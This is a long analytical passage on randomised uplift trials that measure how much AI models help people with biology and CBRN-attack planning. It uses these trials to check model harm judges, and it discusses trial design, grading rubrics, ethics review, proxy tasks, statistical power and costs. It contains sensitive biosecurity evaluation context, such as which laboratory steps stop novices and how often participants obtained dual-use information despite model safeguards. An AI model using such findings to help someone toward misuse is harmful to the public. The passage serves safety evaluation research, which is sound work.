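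For checking harm judgments, final success should be the main outcome, and results for each step can show where a judgment goes wrong. For example, a judge might give high harm scores to answers about choosing DNA. If people with the model chose no better than people without it, the judge was probably rewarding confident mistakes. A single figure for the whole trial wouldn't show which step the judge got wrong.

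Laboratory outcomes also have gaps. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, so its trial did not test the work of obtaining them. Participants did the tasks separately rather than as parts of one project. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by a member of the research team, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. A laboratory result is good evidence about the skill it measures, but a developer who needs to know about another skill will need to measure a different outcome.

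### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller trial shows how easily a physical outcome can lose its usefulness. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model, and the other five could use only the internet. The task, which took about three days, was to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, showed whether the protein was there.

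On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who worked without it. After a second attempt, four of the five in the ChatGPT group had finished. The paper reports three out of five for the internet group, but it also reports one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two. With so few people, neither total is much evidence of the size of an effect, and the paper presents the work as a test of whether such trials are feasible.

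The study measured a physical outcome, but an expert helped participants continue when they got stuck. This kept them in the study so the researchers could watch them attempt every stage, which was useful for a pilot. It also means that some successes may reflect the expert's help, especially in the internet group, where more people got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating the internet group's success rate as the true one.

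Their advice on choosing a task has held up better than their numbers. They want outcomes to depend as little as possible on an observer's opinion, so they would measure how cloudy a sample is rather than rely on a note that the participant got "a high yield". They also want tasks divided into segments that participants can attempt even after failing the previous one. Active Site did this in part by giving everyone the DNA they needed for virus production, whether or not they had succeeded at cloning. But participants still had to succeed at cell culture before trying to make the virus.

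Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, since a task that everyone can do leaves no room for improvement. The Active Site trial met this condition, as only 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence, but its result was still hard to interpret because nearly everyone with a model failed too. The task has to be one that novices can complete only with a helpful model, and researchers can't be sure they have found one until they know how helpful the model is.

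### Trials that grade written plans

Most developers have used a different design, in which participants write a plan and specialists score it. This design requires no laboratory work and can cover parts of an attack that no laboratory trial could include, such as acquiring a dangerous agent or releasing it.

OpenAI published an early example in January 2024, *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (Patwardhan and colleagues). Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. The biologists' GPT-4 was a research version that would answer questions the public version refused. Graders scored the answers out of 10. With GPT-4, the average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students.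 The average completeness score was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant.

In the same month, RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Small teams played attackers and wrote operational plans, which specialists rated for feasibility. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly lower than teams with only the internet, and teams with another scored slightly higher, but neither difference was significant. The chatbots had their ordinary safeguards and sometimes refused requests, so a low score could reflect either the model's limited knowledge or its refusals.

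Both studies used models that are long out of date, so their results are little guide to current ones, but later trials have used the same design. In March 2025, Anthropic described a trial in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* in which novices with its model wrote somewhat better plans than novices without it. Even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Later that year, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the company reported a trial with biologists who had doctorates. On a written task about reconstructing a virus, those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet, though the plans still contained critical errors.

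Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) also reports that biologists with the model wrote plans that scored significantly higher than those of biologists with only the internet. Graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

A figure such as 1.97 is a ratio of average scores, though it looks like the risk ratios from the laboratory trials, which compare success rates. If no plan in either group would work, both success rates are zero and their ratio is undefined, whatever the average scores are. A ratio of rubric scores also depends on how many easy points the rubric includes. Suppose plans written with a model average 60 points out of 100 and the others average 40, which gives a ratio of 1.5. If the rubric gains 50 easy points that every participant earns with the same plan as before, the averages become 110 and 90 out of 150, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. Vaccaro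 and colleagues recommend the ratio partly because it has no units, which they say allows comparisons between studies that measure performance differently, but this claim is too strong for rubric scores.

Vaccaro and colleagues criticize developers' published trials because the companies use different tasks, criteria and ways of reporting, and because existing studies have small samples and missing control groups. So a ratio of about 2 may not mean the same thing in two different trials.

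### Why a score for a plan can't confirm a score for an answer

Using graded plans to confirm a model judge's harm ratings is circular, because the graders and the judge both score text for how useful it looks. Suppose a developer runs a careful trial, with many participants, random assignment, and graders who don't know who had the model. The plans written with the model score higher, and the judge had already rated the model's answers as harmful. The two results agree, but neither shows whether the plans would work.

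Random assignment does not solve this, because the model may have changed the appearance of the plans as well as their substance. For a group's average score,

$$\text{score} = \text{substance} + \text{polish},$$

where polish is the credit that graders give for fluent, detailed and confident writing. Imagine that both groups' plans deserve 40 points for substance. The internet group's writing earns another 4 points and the chatbot's style earns another 12. The averages are 44 and 52, and the trial reports a ratio of about 1.2. All of this apparent uplift is polish. A judge that likes the same style would also have given the chatbot's answers high scores, so the two measures would agree. Concealing which group a plan came from doesn't help here, because the polish is in the plan itself.

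The problem is worst when participants paste the chatbot's answer into their written plans with few changes, because the graders then score nearly the same text as the judge did. Participants can't do this in a laboratory, where they have to do physical work such as keeping cells alive. The extra arm that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, in which the model does the task alone, is therefore especially useful for graded plans.

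Comparing two sets of scores still tests whether they are consistent, which is enough for a developer who only wants a cheaper grader. A trial that grades plans also involves people using the model, so the plans reflect how well those people questioned it and used its answers. The trial does not test whether a plan that graders rate highly would work in the laboratory.

How much that omission matters depends on why beginners fail. If most novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and can't easily get from text, then high scores for plans will greatly overstate what people can do. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that this barrier is weak because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If that is right, a good plan takes a novice much further, and scores for plans are a better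 guide to what people can do. Active Site's results partly support both sides. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which people usually learn from a mentor, but most of the 29 people with a workable approach to cloning did not finish.

### Rubrics built on known points of failure

Defenders of graded plans can reasonably answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that a score needn't be an overall impression. Specialists often know where a procedure fails, so they can list these points before the trial and have graders check each plan against the list. Whether a plan leaves out a necessary stage is close to a matter of fact, however confidently the plan is written. If a model judge gave an answer a high harm score based on a general impression, and the plan based on that answer contains three errors from the list, the comparison has exposed a real fault in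 the judge.

Grading plans against a list works much better if the result isn't reduced to a sum of points. Suppose two plans each have ten necessary steps. The first gets nine steps exactly right but makes a fatal error in the tenth, and scores 90 out of 100. The second does all ten adequately and scores 70. Only the second plan would work, but it gets the lower score. Graders should therefore report how many plans contain no fatal error alongside the average score. For the same reason, Anthropic's remarks about critical errors are more informative than its ratios.

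The developer has to keep the list out of the judge's instructions while testing the judge, because otherwise the comparison would again test only consistency.

Even a good list contains only the failures that its writers thought of. Before the Active Site trial, the researchers estimated from pilot work that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed at cloning, but only about 18% did. Novices also did better at cell culture than expected. Specialists who write a rubric may also misjudge which steps are difficult, since even people who had designed the tasks and tried them out misjudged them this badly. In preparatory work at Los Alamos, an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. A grader would see nothing wrong with the instruction "start the machine" in a written plan.

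Lists can also make a plan look worse than it is. Participants can't revise a written plan after handing it in, but a person in a laboratory can notice that something has gone wrong, ask the chatbot again and retry. Participants in both laboratory trials had more than one try, and some at Los Alamos succeeded only on the second. An error that a grader marks as fatal might only delay a person in the laboratory by two days.

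Software can do some of the checking. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan DNA assembly and runs their plans through a simulator that looks for errors. The simulator is a more independent check than a reader because a plan's style doesn't affect the result. But it reports only the first error that would stop the work, and it can't capture all the variation in materials and handling. The test also uses a model to judge some of the written reasoning, which the paper lists as a limitation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used questions with a fixed answer key for some of its tasks. Such questions also avoid relying on a reader's opinion, but they test something narrower than a plan.

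A more direct solution is to test the rubric in a laboratory trial. Participants would submit a written plan for a safe task before starting it, and graders would check the plan against the rubric's list of errors without knowing whether the participant later succeeded. Suppose 20 of the 50 participants whose plans contain no listed error succeed (40%), compared with five of the 50 whose plans contain at least one (10%). The rubric would then help predict success in the laboratory. If the rates are about the same, the rubric is no better as a reference measure than the harm scores it was supposed to check.

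Such a result would give a developer reason to trust graded plans for similar tasks without running a laboratory trial each time. The developer would still have to assume that the rubric works equally well for tasks that nobody can safely carry out, and that assumption gets weaker the less the dangerous task resembles the safe one.

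## What ethics and security keep out of a trial

No ethics board would let a trial team ask people to make a weapon and count how many succeed. The team has to use a safe task instead of the dangerous one and volunteers instead of attackers, so the trial, like a model judge's rating of the answers, is a proxy for the harm, though a closer one. The team may also have to withhold some of its findings.

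### Ethics review and consent

In the United States, an institutional review board checks the risks to participants before a study recruits anyone. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that research without federal funding may not need this review, but they recommend it because it helps show that the work is legitimate. An outside board approved the Active Site trial's protocol and every later change to it.

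Participants must be free to leave. Hong and colleagues told recruits that they could withdraw without penalty and would still be paid for their time. Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not completing the trial. An attacker might be far more persistent than a paid student, or might give up sooner without pay.

Trials usually use pay as a substitute for an attacker's commitment. Active Site paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that pay could imitate a malicious person's motivation, but they warn that it must not be high enough to be coercive and that it may attract people who care mainly about the money. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people with a moderate reason to succeed, which may be a poor guide to how much it would help someone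 willing to spend years on an attack.

### Participants who might learn something dangerous

A trial could teach somebody a dangerous skill, or hurt a beginner who makes a mistake. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among their criteria for choosing a task. Participants should handle nothing hazardous, and no likely mistake should produce anything hazardous. A task is unsuitable if it uses two harmless materials that become dangerous when mixed, even if the instructions never call for mixing them. Researchers should also watch participants at all times and have clear rules about when to step in, because an observer who helps too much changes the result.

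Active Site added another safeguard by keeping the tasks unconnected, so participants practised several techniques but never combined them in one project. The human cells had tested negative for human pathogens, the bacteria were a harmless strain, and the RNA was unrelated to the virus. Hong and colleagues accept that the results can't show whether a novice could complete a project that combines the techniques. Somebody who manages each part separately may still fail to plan the whole, and this design would capture little of the benefit of a model that is especially good at planning long projects.

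Even with these precautions, participants still learn a general skill. Someone who has learned to grow one kind of cell could probably learn to grow another. But universities teach the same techniques to undergraduates every year, so the trial probably added little risk.

Computer-based trials avoid the laboratory hazards but can expose participants to dangerous information. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. A team running such a study has to decide in advance what participants may see and keep.

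### Agents that nobody may make

When the real product is forbidden, researchers choose a harmless one that calls for similar skills. Researchers at Los Alamos chose proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. Success rates with a harmless product may overstate how often people would succeed with the real one, because someone who spills a harmless virus can clean up and carry on, while someone who spills a dangerous one may fall ill or die.

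The choice of safe task can also greatly change the measured uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, people with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The Active Site trial used models from about the same period, and its estimate for a typical laboratory task was 1.42. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because the first measures accuracy on questions and the second measures success in a laboratory. Still, a developer who looked at only one of these studies would get a very different impression of how much models of that generation help beginners than a developer who looked at only the other.

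Another approach is to have participants plan a dangerous act without carrying it out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study for Amazon in which 527 participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Some had an unreleased model, and others had only a search engine. Specialists then scored the plans and estimated their chances of success without knowing which ones had involved the model. Only the radiological plans met the study's standard for a material improvement.

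Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the chances of success are experts' guesses. For biological plans written with the model's help, scientific specialists put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 7%, while specialists in terrorism and security put it at 25%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure to judge whether the model made attacks reliable enough to cause concern.

The estimates for chemical plans also look odd. The scientific specialists gave an average chance of 11% that an attacker would deliver the weapon and 11% that the attack would cause at least 100 casualties, which would mean that nearly every delivery harmed that many people. In the historical records that Gupta and colleagues consulted, attackers used a chemical agent in 214 of 387 plots, and 11 of those 214 (about 5%) led to 100 or more casualties. The comparison is imperfect because the study's plans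 aimed at mass casualties and many of the historical plots may not have. But the gap is a reason to be cautious about the experts' percentages.

### Volunteers in place of attackers

Researchers can't recruit people who want to kill, so Gupta and colleagues asked participants to imagine being such a person. They gave participants a profile of about a page on the attacker's life, motives and path to extremism, along with a target and a budget, which was $7,500 in every field except nuclear. Participants had six hours to write a plan in the first person.

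Role-play can give participants a goal and a budget, but it can't make them afraid of arrest or willing to risk their own health. Participants also have less time than a real attacker might. Graders were told that a real attacker might have weeks or months, and that they shouldn't penalise brief bullet points if they were fairly certain the writer could have filled in the rest. This is fair to participants who ran out of time, but it makes the score depend partly on the grader's guess about what they knew but didn't write down.

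Laboratory trials usually don't try to imitate malice. They recruit ordinary people and assume that a model would help an attacker of similar skill about as much. In the Active Site trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates, all recruited around Boston. Romero-Severson and colleagues think a truly representative group is probably impossible to recruit, and suggest recording participants' backgrounds in detail so that researchers can learn how different kinds of people use models.

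Studies also differ in whom they count as a "novice". Gupta and colleagues required at least one relevant college course for every field except nuclear, because they reasoned that people with no training couldn't act on a model's guidance. Active Site had no such requirement, and 18% of its participants studied the humanities or other non-scientific subjects. If the two studies produced different results for a model, the difference in participants could be part of the reason.

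### Results that stay private

A trial of dangerous skills may produce information that would help an attacker, such as which steps stop beginners and which questions help them get past those steps. Active Site had an advisory board of specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security assess the risks of publishing, and they authorised it. Two of the trial's funders had a representative on the board, though Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

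Other studies are never published. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift trials and discussed 16 studies with them. Nine of the studies were public and four were under review, but the interviewees didn't expect the other three to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, despite repeated invitations, so companies may hold more unpublished results than this sample suggests. If alarming results are the most likely to stay private, the public record will make uplift look smaller than it is.

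McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) suggest in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, that developers leave hazardous details out of the public report but give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Vaccaro and colleagues want these institutes to review a trial's methods before it begins and keep the plans in a restricted archive, so that researchers can't change their main outcome unnoticed.

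This arrangement would help readers decide whether to believe a trial, but it would not let outsiders check a new model judge against the trial. To do that, they would need to run the judge on the answers participants received, which are among the material most likely to stay private. So either the developer would have to do the comparison itself, or the institute would have to run other people's judges on the restricted data.

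### Testing a safe task by its similarity to the dangerous one

Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology propose a way to find out whether a proxy task is good enough. Researchers would rate each task on 18 features, such as its complexity, how much biology it requires and how easily other people could detect it. They would use a formula to turn the ratings for two tasks into a similarity score. They would then measure uplift on many pairs of safe and dangerous tasks to learn how similar two tasks must be before uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. The paper offers the details as an example for others to refine, but the example has serious problems.

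First, the main text and the appendix set different standards. The main text suggests an R-squared above 0.25, which means that results on the proxy must account for more than a quarter of the variation in results on the other task. The appendix recommends a correlation of at least 0.25. When there is only one predictor, R-squared is the square of the correlation:

$$0.25^2 = 0.0625.$$

A proxy could therefore meet the appendix's standard while accounting for about 6% of the variation in dangerous uplift. It would reduce the typical prediction error by about 3% compared with guessing the average every time. A proxy that just met the main text's standard would reduce the error by about 13%, which still leaves most of the uncertainty.

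The appendix then converts a similarity score $S$ into the probability that a proxy is valid:

$$P(\text{valid}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.75 + 1.59S)}}.$$

In the worked example, the safe task is to design a protocol for making a harmless protein, and the dangerous one is to write a plan for acquiring biological materials that could be misused. Their similarity score is 0.78, which gives the safe task an 88% probability of passing as a proxy. But the same curve gives 68% at a similarity of zero and only 91% at a perfect similarity of 1, so even a proxy with nothing in common with the dangerous task would be more likely than not to pass. Vaccaro and colleagues chose the curve's parameters, 0.75 and 1.59, for illustration and say that real data should replace them, so the 88% is not yet evidence that the proxy works.

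Doubling the weight on every feature halves the similarity score, even though the tasks haven't changed. The score can also hide differences that matter. In the worked example, the two tasks' ratings differ by at most 0.2 on the 14 features that describe the thinking, knowledge and resources involved, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on all four features that describe risk. Any safe proxy will probably show this pattern, since researchers choose it for being less dangerous. Some of the risk features, such as how easily others could detect the work, may well affect how much a model helps.

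The proposal would also need a great many trials. Testing one pair of tasks with one model gives a single data point, which isn't enough to calculate a correlation. Researchers would have to test each pair with several models or several kinds of user.

The most basic obstacle is that the curve requires uplift results from the dangerous tasks. Researchers can collect these results for written plans, like the one in the worked example, but writing a plan to acquire something is a proxy for acquiring it. Researchers cannot ethically collect results for making or releasing a dangerous agent.

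Researchers could still test whether uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on another, which the main text suggests as a first step. The Active Site results are not very encouraging. In the same laboratory and with the same participants, the risk ratio for final success ranged from below 1 in cloning to about 1.5 in virus production, though chance could explain much of the difference. If uplift on one safe task is a poor predictor of uplift on another, developers have little reason to expect it to predict uplift on a dangerous task. Even if it is a good predictor, they would still be assuming that the same holds for the dangerous task, though the assumption would be more reasonable.

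### Whether trials understate or overstate uplift

Trials may understate uplift because participants don't know how to get the most from a model. METR notes in its account of the Active Site trial that a trial measures a model's ability together with people's ability to use it. Participants had only four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. An attacker could practise for months, and other people may build tools that make a model easier to use.

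The 40% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who uploaded more images did better at cell culture, and heavier use of the models didn't clearly predict success either. These comparisons weren't randomised, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help, so images could still be useful. But the trial doesn't show that more uploads would have led to more successes.

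The effect of the time limit is also uncertain, because a longer trial could find higher success rates but a smaller risk ratio. Participants had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study the tasks at home, so more of them would probably succeed with more time. But this is true of both groups, and the six-day head start that people with models had in cell culture would matter less to someone who had a year.

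Other features of the trial probably make success look easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a stocked laboratory, received DNA sequencing results within a day and could work openly. An attacker would have to find the space, equipment and materials without attracting attention, and every question to a company's chatbot could leave a record. The lack of safety classifiers may also have raised the success rate of the group with access to models.

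A trial that supplies a stocked laboratory can overstate a model's gain in percentage points while understating its risk ratio. Suppose a model raises success in the laboratory from 10% to 15%, but only one attacker in ten could obtain the necessary materials, with or without the model. The overall success rates are then 1% and 1.5%, so the risk ratio is still 1.5, but the gain falls from five percentage points to half a point. If the model also doubles the chance of obtaining the materials, the overall rate with the model rises to 3% and the risk ratio to 3.

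The success rates in the Active Site trial are probably too high to apply to real attackers with equally little experience. The risk ratio could be too high or too low, because nobody has measured how much models help people obtain materials or avoid detection. An error of the same size for every model would matter little for checking harm judgments, since the models would keep their order. Testing unpractised users could matter more, because if they can't get the best from either model, the trial may not show the difference between a good one and an excellent one.

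### Novices or experts

Some biosecurity writers argue that novices are the wrong people to study in these trials. An expert knows what to ask, recognises a bad answer and may need help with only one missing step, so these writers expect experts to gain dangerous abilities from a model before novices do. If developers wait for a trial to show that novices benefit, experts may have been benefiting for a long time. Past attacks give the argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with advanced scientific training. The FBI concluded that a senior biodefence researcher carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

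The usual reply is that novices vastly outnumber experts. If a country has 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 biologists, and one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack, that makes 100 novices and, on average, 0.1 experts. A model that raises the novices' chance of success by one percentage point adds one expected successful attack, while raising the experts' chance by 20 points adds only 0.02. On these numbers, novices add more to the risk unless they gain less than 0.02 of a percentage point. No trial of a few hundred people could detect a gain that small, so a trial that finds no uplift among novices doesn't show that experts are the greater risk.

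Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out experts. They say that safety policies mostly focus on whether a model newly enables people who couldn't otherwise pose a threat, which fairly describes the question their study was meant to answer. They also say that including experts would confuse existing skill with help from the model and inflate the measured effect. This reason is weak, because a control group of equally skilled experts would have the same existing skill. Experts who can succeed without the model also have less room to improve, so the measured effect would more likely be too small.

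The practical objections to expert trials are stronger. METR expects these trials to be harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at new research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ more from one another than beginners do. A biologist with three years of experience and one with 20 may both count as experts, and chance could put most of the stronger experts in the same group if the trial is small.

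One solution is to have each expert do one task with the model and a similarly difficult one without it, with half the experts using the model first. The Amazon study shows why the order matters. One of its groups wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second, but nobody revised a plan without the model. Any improvement could have come from the second day's work.

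The evidence so far doesn't settle whether novices or experts gain first. OpenAI's 2024 study included both biologists and students, but gave them different versions of the model. *LLM Novice Uplift* found that novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed a comparison. That suggests novices can already get a lot from a model on computer-based tasks, although the study didn't test how much models would have helped the experts.

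Developers who worry about both novices and specialists will need trials of both. An answer in technical shorthand may be useless to a novice but save a specialist a month of work. If developers had checked a model judge only against novice trials, it could give that answer a low harm score and still appear well validated.

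## Sample size, cost and time

A trial of novices and a trial of specialists would each need enough people to distinguish the model's effect from chance. That number depends mainly on how often people succeed without the model and how large an effect the developer wants to detect. When success is as rare as it was in the Active Site trial, detecting a moderate effect takes hundreds of people.

### How many people a trial needs

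Two groups will rarely do equally well, even if the model makes no difference. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A trial's power is the probability that it will find a significant difference if the model has an effect of a given size. At 80% power, a common target, one trial in five would miss that effect.

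A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each arm:

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the success rate without the model and $p_1$ is the rate with it. $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, at the 5% level. $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for 80% power and 1.645 for 95%.

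In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence. If a model doubled that to 13.2%, a trial with 80% power would need

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.842)^2 \times (0.066 \times 0.934 + 0.132 \times 0.868)}{0.066^2} \approx 318$$

people in each arm. A fivefold rise is far easier to find:

| Success rate with the model | People per arm, 80% power | People per arm, 95% power |
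|---|---|---|
| 13.2% (double) | 318 | 526 |
| 33% (five times) | 32 | 53 |

The numbers differ so much because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, which is 6.6 percentage points for a doubling and 26.4 for a fivefold rise. (The approximation is rough for small groups. The usual correction for small counts raises the 32 to about 39.)

The Active Site trial had about 77 people per arm. By the same formula, it had a 99% chance of detecting a rise to five times the internet group's rate, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 3.3 times, and only a 28% chance of detecting a doubling.

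Small trials that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size. With five successes in the internet group, the other group would have needed 13, or about 2.6 times the rate, for a significant result. A model that doubled the success rate would produce about ten successes on average. The trial would therefore probably miss the doubling, and if it did detect it, the published ratio would probably be too high.

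Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people per arm gave 90% power for a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. A two-sided test would have needed about 89. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed for a companion study, predicted lower rates of 12% and 27%, which would have required about 116 per arm even with the one-sided test. The actual rates were lower still, and Hong and colleagues describe the trial as underpowered.

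A small pilot would not have given a better estimate of the success rate, though a larger one might have. If the true rate is 6.6%, a pilot with ten people has about an even chance of producing no successes. The required sample size depends heavily on the baseline. Detecting a doubling takes about 86 people per arm if 18.8% succeed without the model, and about 2,300 if only 1% do.

Choosing an easier task doesn't always make an effect easier to detect. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so no model could have doubled that rate. If the true gap is the same as the observed one, about 13.5 percentage points, a two-sided test would need about 200 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting it.

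Checking a harm judgment can take even more people, since the developer wants to know which of two models helps more. Suppose one model raises the success rate from 6.6% to 9.9% and another raises it to 13.2%. Telling the two apart with 80% power would take about 1,470 people per arm.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

If a model doubles the success rate, a trial with a 28% chance of detecting this will show no significant difference 72% of the time, and a developer who reads that result as "no uplift" will be wrong. Smaller trials miss real effects more often, so a developer who wanted a reassuring result could make one more likely by recruiting fewer people.

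An equivalence test removes that advantage, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend one whenever a result isn't significant. Researchers first decide which effects would be too small to matter, such as any risk ratio between 0.5 and 2. They then run two one-sided tests, one to show that the true ratio is above the lower limit and the other that it is below the upper limit. They can claim that the effect is too small to matter only if both tests succeed. For a claim about safety, the upper limit is what matters. A small trial will usually fail this test, so whoever claims that a model is safe has to pay for enough participants to show it.

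In the Active Site trial, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio ran up to 2.62, so the trial is good evidence against a fivefold rise but can't exclude a doubling. The limit on the risk ratio has to be set before the results are known, because someone who had already seen the 2.62 could set it at 3 and announce that the models had passed. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that even a randomised trial is hard to interpret if nobody specified the uplift threshold in advance.

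Ruling out an effect also takes many people. If 6.6% of participants succeed with or without the model, a trial would need about 175 people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 6.6 percentage points, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the model raises the success rate by 30%, from 6.6% to about 8.6%, the trial would need about 406 people per arm, because the true gain is closer to the 6.6-point gain being ruled out.

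### What the Active Site trial cost

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author's account published by METR. That is about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants. A team of four worked on it for over a year, designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval, recruiting participants and running the eight weeks of sessions. Four frontier models came out while the trial was running. The co-author says companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release.

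During the trial, participants in the AI group also got access to two new models, GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session. The trial therefore measured the effect of a changing set of models, and its result can't be attributed to any one of them. A developer checking a model judge against that result would have to decide which models' answers to score and how much weight to give each.

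At $12,400 a person, a trial with 318 people per arm would cost about $7.9 million, and one with 526 per arm about $13.1 million. These figures are probably too high, because the co-author says most of the costs are fixed. If three quarters of the $1.9 million were fixed, for example, the smaller trial would cost about $3.4 million.

According to the same account, adding another model is straightforward once a team has recruited participants. This is true if everyone in the AI group can use the new model alongside the others, as in this trial. But a developer who wants a separate result for each model needs a separate arm for each. The arms can share one control group, so testing four models with 318 people per arm would take 1,590 people instead of the 2,544 needed for four separate trials.

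The co-author compares the trial's cost with that of two biology benchmarks, estimating $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and giving $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The trial's cost falls between them. But these figures are for creating the benchmarks. Testing another model on an existing benchmark costs far less, while a trial needs new participants each time. The co-author responds that models "beat" most benchmarks within months, so developers have to keep paying for new ones, and the yearly costs are closer than they first appear.

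On this view, the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who are very good at running operations. AI companies could pool money for trials, or government AI safety institutes could run them, but it is harder to find a team that can teach novices to use new models well, or search hundreds of pages of conversation for the places where a model gave wrong advice. The account also advertises jobs at Active Site, so its author has a reason to stress hiring, but the claim is believable because a single result took four people a year.

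The argument is strongest for trials the size of Active Site's. A trial large enough to detect a doubling could also run short of laboratory space. Active Site split its participants between morning and afternoon sessions so that there would be enough workstations. A trial with 636 people would need a much larger laboratory or about four rounds the size of Active Site's. Four eight-week rounds would take 32 weeks, even with no breaks between them.

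### What practitioners find difficult

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, who described similar problems in trials on subjects from biology to law. The practitioners' studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A study with 110 participants split equally between two arms would have about a 96% chance of detecting a fivefold rise and a 21% chance of detecting a doubling, if its baseline matched Active Site's.

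Suitable participants can be expensive to recruit. One interviewee studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Another pointed out that reviewers may ask how a different model would have done, which would mean recruiting a new group of participants.

Models can also change during a study without anyone telling the researchers. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone using the model gets the change at the same time, the comparison with the control group can still be fair, though it no longer describes a single fixed model. If some participants get the new version before others, the comparison may be unreliable. Both problems become more likely the longer a trial runs.

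People in the control group may also use AI when they aren't supposed to. One interviewee expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably can't get the drug. If a tenth of the control group gets the full benefit of a model, the measured gap between the groups shrinks by a tenth, and the trial needs about a quarter more people to keep the same power. In the Active Site trial, only four of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

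Some of the interviewees' suggestions would save money. Several organisations could share a library of tested tasks, and AI agents could try a study's tasks before people do, which might reveal faulty instructions cheaply. Developers could guarantee researchers access to a fixed version of a model for the length of a study. One interviewee suggested using staged product launches, in which some customers get a model before others, as natural experiments. This could work well for studying productivity, but it is a poor fit for dangerous skills because a company has no safe way to test whether early customers have become better at making a virus.

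### How strict the statistics should be

Researchers disagree about how much evidence a trial should provide, partly because they worry about different mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues think that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They ask for at least 95% power at the 5% significance level to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. They also want researchers who test many outcomes to report results with and without correction for multiple comparisons, since strict corrections can hide a real risk.

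Requiring high power makes sense, but a fivefold effect is too large to be the smallest effect a trial is designed to detect. The largest ratio in their own table of published trials is 2.5, for Claude Opus 4, and *LLM Novice Uplift* reports 4.16. A trial planned around a fivefold effect would need only 53 people per arm at Active Site's baseline, and it would probably miss a doubling. A fivefold rise is also impossible if more than 20% of people succeed without the model.

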